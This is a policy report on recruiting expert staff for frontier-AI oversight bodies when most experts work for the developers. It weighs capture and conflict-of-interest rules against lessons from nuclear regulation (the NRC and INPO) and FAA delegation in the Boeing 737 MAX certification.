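# Starting an oversight body for frontier AI when most of the experts work for the developers

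## Why a new AI overseer has to recruit from the companies it oversees

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train these models and are known as frontier developers. Since 2023, several governments have set up organisations to examine what the developers build, and private evaluators have also appeared. Some can give orders, while others can only test, read and report. In this report, an oversight body is any organisation, public or private, that examines developers on behalf of others, whether or not it can give them orders.

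A new AI overseer needs staff who understand frontier models, and most of the people who understand them best work for the developers or did until recently. These recruits bring expertise, but they often also own company shares, have friends at the firm and think they might go back one day. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and auditing faced the same difficulty before AI regulators did.

### What the staff must be able to do

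The work comes down to four tasks, and they depend to very different degrees on having worked inside a developer.

Of the skills an overseer needs, test design is the easiest for outsiders to learn. A test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, consists of a set of problems, software that lets the model act on them, and a way to score the result. A common mistake is to set the model up badly and then conclude from its failure that it lacks the ability. Avoiding this takes good machine-learning engineers and some patience, both of which can be found outside the developers.

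Judging a safety argument is harder. Before a release, a developer may write out why it thinks the model is safe enough. It might argue that the model scored low on certain tests and that safeguards block the misuse that remains. A reviewer has to find the premise the argument most depends on and ask whether it holds. The model may have recognised the test as a test, for example, or nobody may have tried the safeguard against a determined attacker. A careful academic can do much of this from the document alone.

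The overseer's staff must also read the company's internal training logs, incident reports and records of AI agents at work inside the company. Someone who has run a large training job knows what a normal log looks like and can spot an unusual one. Staff must also notice what is missing, such as the result of an experiment that any competent safety team would have run. Outsiders are weakest at this, because published papers are a poor guide to what a company normally keeps private.

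Developers choose what to show an overseer, so what they leave out matters. Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews with AI policy experts from early 2024 in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. In nine of them, the experts mentioned "information management", in which a company withholds information that would hurt it and releases information that helps it. One interviewee recalled the racially targeted housing advertisements that Facebook made possible, and said companies sometimes broke long-standing rules online for ten years because the enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

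The case for inside experience rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measurement. The experience also goes out of date because developers' methods change quickly. An insider who left two years ago knows the company's habits but not its current systems. Inside experience is also not enough by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of developers, calls for deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance together. Few individuals have all of that expertise, so in practice it has to come from a team.

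### Where the experts work and what they earn

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, says the expertise needed to govern frontier technology is "almost entirely" inside the regulated firms. It adds that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more.

Anthropic's share prospectus shows how much more developers can pay. The company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That implies about 5,300 employees, at a cost of nearly $1.3 million each per year. The average covers everyone on the payroll and measures the company's expense rather than the cash employees receive, but few public bodies could come near it. (The section on the UK AI Security Institute gives that body's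 pay.) Revenue per employee was $6.6 million (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Staff therefore cost Anthropic roughly a fifth of its revenue, and it could probably outbid a government for anyone it badly wanted to keep.

The best figures for the other two large developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are older. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn listed about 6,500 staff at each company in August 2025. Only some of these people do research, and even fewer work on safety.

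### Capture and the revolving door

Capture is industry influence that leads an overseer to act for the industry and against the public interest. Wei and colleagues insist that an outcome counts as capture only if industry influenced it and the public is worse off as a result. An overseer that drops a useless test because a developer's engineers explained why it was useless has not been captured. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms used strict rules to keep competitors out. Most of the interviewees instead feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none.

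Capture can also be strong or weak, a distinction Von Knebel borrows from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Regulation under weak capture still helps the public, though less than it should, whereas under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation. The difference affects how much risk a new body should accept when hiring insiders. If the likely result is weak capture, a somewhat compromised overseer may still be better than an unstaffed one.

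The interviewees most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies steer which problems policymakers discuss. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. But these experts were talking mainly about lawmaking. At the time, nobody was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union, and most of the experts did not think capture had yet happened. An overseer that employs inspectors faces a greater risk from influence through its own staff than from these channels.

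One of these is the revolving door, the movement of people between an overseer and the firms it oversees. It works in both directions. A recruit from industry may go easy on former colleagues, and an official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on a future employer. Two interviewees thought this was not yet a major issue in AI policy. Others expected it to grow once rules took effect, and one compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts have no industry ties and would not look for an industry job after government. (Statistical studies of people who change sides come up in the section on audit regulation.)

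The other kind of capture is cultural, and it can happen without a bribe or a job offer. The overseer's staff may identify with the company's people, have personal relationships with them, or look up to them. None of the interviewees thought regulators identified with the AI industry, but a body that hires from the industry would take on staff who already do. Even critics of the companies have ties to them. One researcher recalled asking a circle of people at an AI ethics conference, all "very critical" of corporate influence, how many had ever had an affiliation with DeepMind, and a large share had.

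To limit these risks, an overseer has conflict-of-interest rules on shareholdings, past employers and future jobs. A recruit may have to sell shares (divestment), stay out of cases that involve a former employer (recusal), or wait for a fixed time after leaving one side before working for the other (a cooling-off period). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods, public registers of conflicts, disclosure of financial ties and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to the company it audits. An order to sell shares at the wrong moment could cost a recruit from an AI company more than they would earn in years of public service. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at $1.5 trillion.

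Rules of this kind can address financial interests and the timing of job moves, but they do much less about friendship or admiration. Many of the interviewees thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely hopeless. The rules can also be hard to apply, because government ethics offices often do not know the AI industry well enough to tell what a particular job at a company involves, according to one interviewee.

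### The three-way trade-off

Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of people who are qualified, willing and allowed to work for a new oversight body, while loose rules raise the risk of capture by the developers. Hiring only outsiders avoids most conflicts of interest, but may leave the body unable to interpret developers' internal evidence or notice what is missing from it.

Von Knebel points out that an understaffed regulator relies more on the firms it regulates for information and even staff. Conflict-of-interest rules strict enough to leave posts unfilled can therefore lead to capture too. Cooling-off periods after the job also deter some applicants, because they limit recruits' later career options.

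A small calculation shows how the pieces fit. All the numbers in it are invented.

Recruits = outsiders × share willing + insiders × share willing × share passing the conflict rules

Suppose 1,000 people in the world can do the work, and 900 of them work for the developers. Of the 100 outsiders, 30% (30 people) would take the job. Only 5% of the insiders (45 people) would, because of the pay. The body needs a team of six evaluators for each of six developers, or 36 people in all.

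| Policy | Outsiders | Insiders | Recruits | Compared with 36 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict rules | 30 | 45 | 75 | 39 to spare |
| Rules that 20% of willing insiders pass | 30 | 9 | 39 | 3 to spare |
| Outsiders only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 short |

Without conflict-of-interest rules, the body has more candidates than posts, though most of them work for the developers. It can barely fill every post under strict rules, and four resignations would leave it short of staff. It needs at least six people from the developers, so about 13% of those willing to join must pass the rules for it to have just enough staff.

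But the shares in the formula are not independent. If the same strict rules also deter half of the insiders who would otherwise have joined, only four or five get through and the body falls short again.

The body could also bar staff from examining a former employer. If four of the nine insiders who pass come from developer A, three from B and two from C, 35 people are still eligible for the six posts on the team for A. The rule would leave enough eligible people to fill every post.

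If evaluators can't examine their former employers, the team at developer A has nobody who has seen A's systems from the inside, because A's former employees are examining other companies. More knowledge is lost when evaluators have worked at several developers. In September 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* described a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic and was now leaving the industry. Under the rule, he could examine neither company. If many insiders have careers like his, the experienced evaluators will end up examining the smaller developers, and mainly outsiders will examine the largest ones, where most of the experienced evaluators trained.

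The body can also have enough staff but too few with experience at the developers. If it wants two former insiders on each team, it needs twelve, but under the strict rules it would have only nine.

### How many capable outsiders there are

The example assumed 100 outsiders. The most systematic attempt to count some real ones is a March 2026 study by Schons and colleagues, which looked for machine-learning researchers inside IT consultancies. The team gathered company names from the business database Crunchbase, research-paper affiliations and personal contacts. It screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. Those 403 employed about 3.27 million people in total.

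To count as a researcher, a person had to be able to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why a training run had gone wrong, and understand research papers. Two reviewers checked 585 LinkedIn CVs by hand against this standard, and 153 passed. The team then tested keyword filters and language models on the same CVs, kept the best three of each, and fed their yes-or-no results into a probit model, which estimates how likely each person is to qualify. The probit model allows for the tendency of several filters or language models to misclassify the same CV. It correctly identified 79% of the qualified people and 93% of the unqualified.

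The central estimate was 1,121 researchers, about one in 2,900 employees, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. About 79% of them worked at just 81 of the firms.

The wide interval is justified, and the true uncertainty may be greater. A method that wrongly accepts 7% of unqualified people would, by itself, pick out some 240,000 of them in a population of 3.27 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the model's starting assumption about how common the skill is, which ranges from 10% of staff at firms with under 100 people to 0.1% at firms with over 10,000. For the biggest firms, Schons and colleagues had only keyword counts and had to simulate the individual verdicts. When they tried the same method on Anthropic, it found nine researchers among 2,000 staff, a figure they call implausibly low and attribute to assumptions that suit consultancies rather than frontier developers.

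A practical trial gives firmer evidence that at least some of the talent is real. The team approached 97 organisations, more than half of them from outside the 403, and eight went on to do a three-day job building a method that removes chosen knowledge from a trained model in stages. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. Two of the eight worked for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Even the top rate comes to about $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year, a little over half the cost of an average Anthropic employee.

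This is encouraging for one of an overseer's four tasks, because people who can do that job in three days can build tests. But even the very good firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the work should achieve, and a new overseer is short of such people. The study also measured only ability. If one in ten of these researchers were willing to take an oversight job (another invented figure), the interval would shrink to between 25 and 317 people, and the low end would not fill the 36 posts. Some consultancies may also have developers as clients, so their staff would not be fully outsiders.

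### Insiders who want to leave

The remaining way to enlarge the pool is to persuade more insiders to come, and a few were already making the move in the autumn of 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained a decision to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton doubted that the political will to slow AI development would appear while nobody outside the companies could see the frontier, and wanted to show that independent checks are possible. The essay does not mention money. In it, Benton severely criticizes the whole industry, including Anthropic, but also vouches for the sincerity of a former manager there. A tie like that need not make anyone lenient, but a cooling-off period would not remove it.

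On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, called for more such departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of shipping the next model. He granted the main counterargument, that people inside have far more information and resources than the public does. If the most safety-minded staff leave, the developers lose them, but an overseer gains only those who choose oversight as their next job.

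In the invented example, a call that raised the share of willing insiders from 5% to 10% would lift recruits under the strict rules from 39 to 48, enough for a real margin. But Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, rather than for an overseer. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. An oversight body that hoped to benefit from his appeal would compete with it for the same people.

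## Nuclear power: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspectors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave it a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. At first, the AEC owned every reactor in the country and employed or funded almost everyone who understood them. It could easily find people able to judge whether a reactor was safe, but those people depended on the agency that wanted the reactor built.

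### One agency to promote reactors and regulate them

In June 1947 the AEC appointed a Reactor Safeguard Committee of leading nuclear experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), an official history, describes its method. The designers of each reactor had to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment that would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse. If it succeeded, it rejected the designers' analysis. The committee's first engineer thought safeguards should rest on operating experience, of which there was very little, and resigned after one meeting.

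Teller's friends, who were impatient for progress, called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The AEC's commissioners valued the group's frank advice but asked it only about technical hazards, and decided for themselves how to weigh safety against the rest of the programme.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had considered separate agencies. But technical staff were scarce, and two agencies would have competed for the same people. According to Mazuzan and Walker, a conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback by comparison.

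The part-time committee soon had too much work, so in 1955 the AEC began to hire full-time safety reviewers. Its new licensing division had 143 people at the end of that year, but the hazards staff consisted of one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries when it joined. Within a year it had fourteen professionals. Clifford Beck, who became their chief, had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and then set up the university programme that awarded the first doctorates in nuclear engineering. C. Rogers McCullough, the deputy director for hazards, was on leave from the chemical company Monsanto and stayed for less than a year. He also continued to chair the advisory committee, which gave a second opinion on the applications his own staff reviewed, and some of its members were uneasy about his dual role.

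A dispute in 1956 showed how the AEC's double role could undermine good technical advice. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that the AEC's advisory committee found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report and, despite the committee's doubts, granted a conditional permit by three votes to one.

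The Joint Committee then asked its staff whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress made smaller changes instead. It gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on each application. These changes made expert advice harder to hide without requiring a second set of experts.

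Criticism of the double role grew anyway. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that the agency's radiation limits could allow 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought the two had greatly overstated the risk, but the claim carried weight because it came from insiders. In 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases from reactors by a factor of about 100. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems began in 1972 and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about its rules.

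### What the 1974 split changed

On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Loss of public trust was one reason for the split. Another was the energy crisis, which had led President Nixon to ask for an agency that could license plants faster.

The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work, along with its rules and two decades of licensing practice. The national laboratories and the AEC's large technical staff went to the other successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration. The split therefore did little to enlarge the pool of independent experts. Its main effect was that officials with a duty to promote reactors could no longer overrule the regulators on safety.

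The regulators also kept some old assumptions, including the view, long shared with the industry, that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely start with a break in a large pipe. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 started with a valve that stuck open. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the reactor core melted. Walker and Wellock note that similar malfunctions had already happened elsewhere, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. The NRC had been independent for four years by then but still knew too little about how plants ran from day to day.

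### How the industry's institute works

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident called for stricter government standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes INPO's methods more fully and examines it as a possible model for offshore drilling.

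INPO drew its early leaders from the nuclear navy. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. Another admiral, Bob Willard, later ran INPO (NRC 2026). INPO matches industry salaries, which it can do because the utilities fund it. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, 400 people would cost more than $500 million a year.

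An INPO review team has about 20 members. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are working plant employees who join for a single review. These visiting employees cannot come from the utility under inspection, but up to two-thirds of the team still have jobs to return to at other utilities. INPO accepts this conflict of interest because it wants reviewers who know how a well-run control room currently operates.

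INPO relied heavily on loaned staff. It reviewed 66 sites every two years, or 33 a year, with about 660 places to fill on review teams. Each regular inspector did four or five reviews a year, so about 50 permanent inspectors and 50 on long-term loan would have covered two-thirds of those places. Short-term visitors filled the other 220. An overseer that employed all its reviewers full-time would have needed about 50% more inspectors.

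Each review takes five or six weeks, including two on site. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, engineering and training. If the team finds a large enough gap, INPO records the gap and its causes, then checks that the plant closes it, according to an INPO executive in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO shares useful lessons with every other plant without naming the site.

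INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which means a shutdown. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, which has a wider audience, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

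Plant owners want good grades from INPO for financial reasons as well as to avoid embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer can read the grades at INPO's office, though it gets no copies, and it charges well-graded plants less. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 no utility had ever left INPO. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, adds that federal law in effect makes plant owners insure one another against accidents. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared exposure.

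INPO acted against a member at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but only after years of private pressure, and the NRC, not INPO, had the power to close the plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent more inspectors and more letters. Its president told the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

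### Did it make plants safer?

Plants did improve. The oil-spill commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates" since the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. During the same years, the NRC also stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened the training and licensing of operators, and opened an office to study data from running plants. INPO puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so the utilities had commercial reasons to improve too.

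Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO was a powerful force for change. Interviews are good evidence of how managers responded to pressure, and Peach Bottom supports Rees's account. But they can't establish what the accident record would have been with a stronger NRC and no INPO. The safest reading is that INPO, backed by a government regulator, improved how plants were run, though nobody has isolated the size of its effect.

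### Secrecy and the hole at Davis-Besse

INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. It meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. When someone requested INPO reports under the freedom of information law, the NRC (2019) asked INPO for its view and then treated the reports as confidential commercial information. The public therefore has to trust INPO, most of whose board members run utilities, to decide when a problem is serious enough to report to the NRC.

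The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the hardest case for this arrangement. Cracks had already been found at similar plants, in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. According to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, the NRC prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. On 5 March, workers found a hole the size of a football in the lid, where leaking acid had eaten away the steel. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* gives that date and reports a fine of more than $5 million. The hole caused no accident, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

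*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force blamed the plant's owner, the NRC and the wider industry for failing to follow up on experience at other plants. That finding counts against INPO, because spreading such lessons was one of its main jobs. INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether its reviewers missed the warning signs or saw them and relied on private pressure.

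But publicity alone would not have been enough at Davis-Besse. The NRC also failed there, even though it held public records, had inspectors at the plant and could have ordered a shutdown. INPO's defenders can reply that confidentiality brings out information a regulator would never see. A plant manager has less to fear from admitting a weakness to visiting engineers than to an official who can issue a fine, and a utility is more willing to lend staff if their notes will not end up in a lawsuit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does.

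This is a good argument for keeping interviews and working notes private, but a much weaker one for hiding a plant's grade from the regulator or letting a board of the plant's peers choose what to report. If the NRC received every low grade in confidence, managers would still have some protection from the press and the courts. They would probably be a little less frank, but the NRC would not depend on INPO's judgement about which problems were serious.

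### Why the navy mattered

The navy gave INPO people who understood reactors and did not owe their careers to the utilities. The Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, whereas only six sizeable commercial reactors had begun operating by 1962. The navy trained and paid its own officers and crews, so a retired captain could be blunt with a utility's chief executive without endangering a career at that company. His knowledge was relevant because most American nuclear power plants use the same basic type of reactor as a submarine.

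This was possible because the government wanted reactors for its own use. It owned the ships, ran the reactors and paid private companies to build them. Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, an official history, describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme, personally controlled huge sums in contracts. Companies feared him, and many people who worked for them hated him. As the customer, the navy could demand technical knowledge from its suppliers without asking permission to inspect them.

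Many Navy veterans had spent their working lives with nuclear power, and plenty of others went to work for the utilities, so they were not neutral about it. Their training could guard against financial dependence, but not against the shared outlook that leads to cultural capture. The supply of veterans also took a long time to build up. INPO was founded nearly 25 years after the Nautilus first sailed.

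The AI equivalent would be a public body that trained and ran large models for its own use, producing engineers who had never worked for a developer. Six willing recruits from such a programme would fill the gap at the earlier hypothetical overseer that hired only outsiders. But a government that started the programme after noticing the shortage would wait years for them.

INPO could borrow staff from industry more easily than an AI overseer could. It had 26 utilities to draw on, so it lost little by excluding the one under inspection, and most utilities then served separate regions and had few secrets to keep from one another. Frontier developers are fewer and compete directly. A developer might reasonably object to a rival's engineer reading its training logs, and any industry-funded AI standards body would face this problem.

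### The NRC and INPO since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its rules and, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That brings back part of the double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress ended in 1974. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended.

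By September 2026 the overhaul covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The committee questioned whether the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of the changes on safety and independent oversight. Industry had also asked for changes inside the agency. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) recommended "streamlining" the NRC's research office, investigators and inspector general, all of which help the agency check what companies and its own managers say.

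Staffing is also a problem again. The NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors, and GAO urged it in *Nuclear Power* (2026) to assess its workforce needs better. Meanwhile, the NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

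That defence has some force for existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO, but much less for the start-ups now designing reactors. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Most had never built a reactor, and they had not experienced the savings that keep utilities loyal to INPO. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

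## Aircraft certification: safety checks done by the manufacturer's employees

American aircraft certification lets employees check their own company's work, which INPO does not allow at utilities. Most of the engineers who check a new Boeing design on the government's behalf are Boeing employees. Regulators call this delegation. It avoids the recruitment problem because the regulator does not have to persuade anyone to leave the company or take a pay cut.

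### From appointed individuals to company units

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American aircraft design before airlines can use it. A major project can take five years and produce far more paperwork than the agency's staff could check alone. Federal law therefore lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to "a qualified private person", as FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. The agency has done this for more than 50 years and has relied on it more as aircraft have become more complex.

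Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were consultants, but an FAA contact supervised each one's work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an engineer who served under both this system and its successor. The engineer said that under the older system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if decisions did not match what the FAA would have done.

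The FAA's 2005 rule, *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*, created a successor system that let the agency delegate more kinds of tasks to more organisations. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. Because Boeing had extensive experience with delegation, it could appoint its unit members with little FAA involvement. By the time of the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of them. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

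The plan was for companies to check familiar, low-risk items while the FAA checked anything new or critical to safety. This division requires someone at the FAA who can tell the two kinds of items apart.

### One certification, step by step

The FAA issues a type certificate for a design, and every plane built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX's type certificate on 30 June 2012. It presented the plane as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so unchanged parts could meet older rules. Experts still disagree about whether treating the MAX as a new design would have brought closer scrutiny.

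Boeing's engineers then wrote certification plans, which set out the analysis or test that would show compliance with each rule. The FAA can send a plan back. In October 2019, during the redesign that followed two crashes, Boeing submitted a plan for certifying the software in the MAX's flight-control computer. Boeing's letter to the agency shows that the FAA commented on the draft and that Boeing resubmitted it, asking for a reply by 9 January 2020.

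The company also works out what could fail and how serious each failure would be. The more serious the failure, the rarer it has to be and the more attention it gets. Boeing writes the tests and runs them. An FAA engineer or a unit member witnesses them, and a unit member signs a form stating that the results meet the rule. If the FAA has delegated the item, that signature is final. Otherwise it is a recommendation, and an FAA engineer decides.

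| Step | If the FAA keeps the item | If the FAA delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan, analysis and test | Boeing's project engineers | Boeing's project engineers |
| Accept the plan | FAA engineer | Unit member |
| Run the test | Boeing | Boeing |
| Witness the test | FAA engineer, or a unit member sent instead | Unit member |
| Sign that the result meets the rule | FAA engineer, usually on a unit member's recommendation | Unit member |
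| Issue the type certificate | FAA | FAA |

Boeing departed from this pattern in one respect. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators, under an independent chair. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's unit members did not sign recommendations for the flight-test reports the FAA had kept for itself. The FAA therefore received that data without any unit member vouching for it.

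The FAA issued the MAX's type certificate on 8 March 2017.

### The case for delegation

A manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any outside inspector could. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes delegation as a "pool of expertise" that most of the world's aviation regulators use. It says that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

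The volume of work also makes delegation hard to avoid. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 (32%) and 79 of 91 by November 2016 (87%). These percentages count trivial and critical items equally, so they are a poor guide to how much of the risk Boeing was checking. But they show that the FAA would have needed a far larger staff to do the work itself.

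Defenders of the system can also point out that American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. That record is evidence against a basic flaw in certification, though it also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. It also excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The FAA's acting head was still citing the figure in May 2019, two months after the second crash.

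### What the FAA did not know about the MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

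On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016 it gave the software more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, but did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

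Some FAA staff may have been briefed on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they could not have learned from the certification documents which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across updates to older 737 paperwork. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The agency had at first kept the MCAS-related safety documents for its own review, but later delegated those too.

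### Three different failures

Some of what went wrong would probably not have happened if the 1,500 unit members had been government employees with the same skills and the same access to Boeing's offices, but the rest had little to do with who employed them.

Silence from the unit members is the clearest failure of delegation. The House committee documented four cases in which unit members knew something important and did not tell the FAA:

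- In 2013, one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The meeting's minutes warned that calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later argued that the meeting had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes limit that name to internal use.
- In 2016, another asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.
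- Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic".
- In 2017, one knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work.

Not all of these silences broke a rule, and Boeing's procedures encouraged them. A unit member with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. Members could contact the FAA directly only with technical questions about an accepted way of showing compliance, and afterward had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

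Managers also put pressure on unit members. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the members who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of pressure. Democratic staff wrote the House report and examined no other manufacturer's unit, so it is poor evidence about delegation in general. Its evidence about Boeing is stronger because it draws on the company's own survey and emails, and two senior managers of the MAX programme confirmed that they had known about the survey.

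The handling of the simulator result was also a failure of disclosure. Boeing had no duty to share the result with the FAA, and if government employees had done the unit members' work, they might never have seen it. Even a regulator that does all its own reviewing depends on the manufacturer to describe the product. The remedy is a duty to disclose, with penalties for failing to do so, whoever does the checking.

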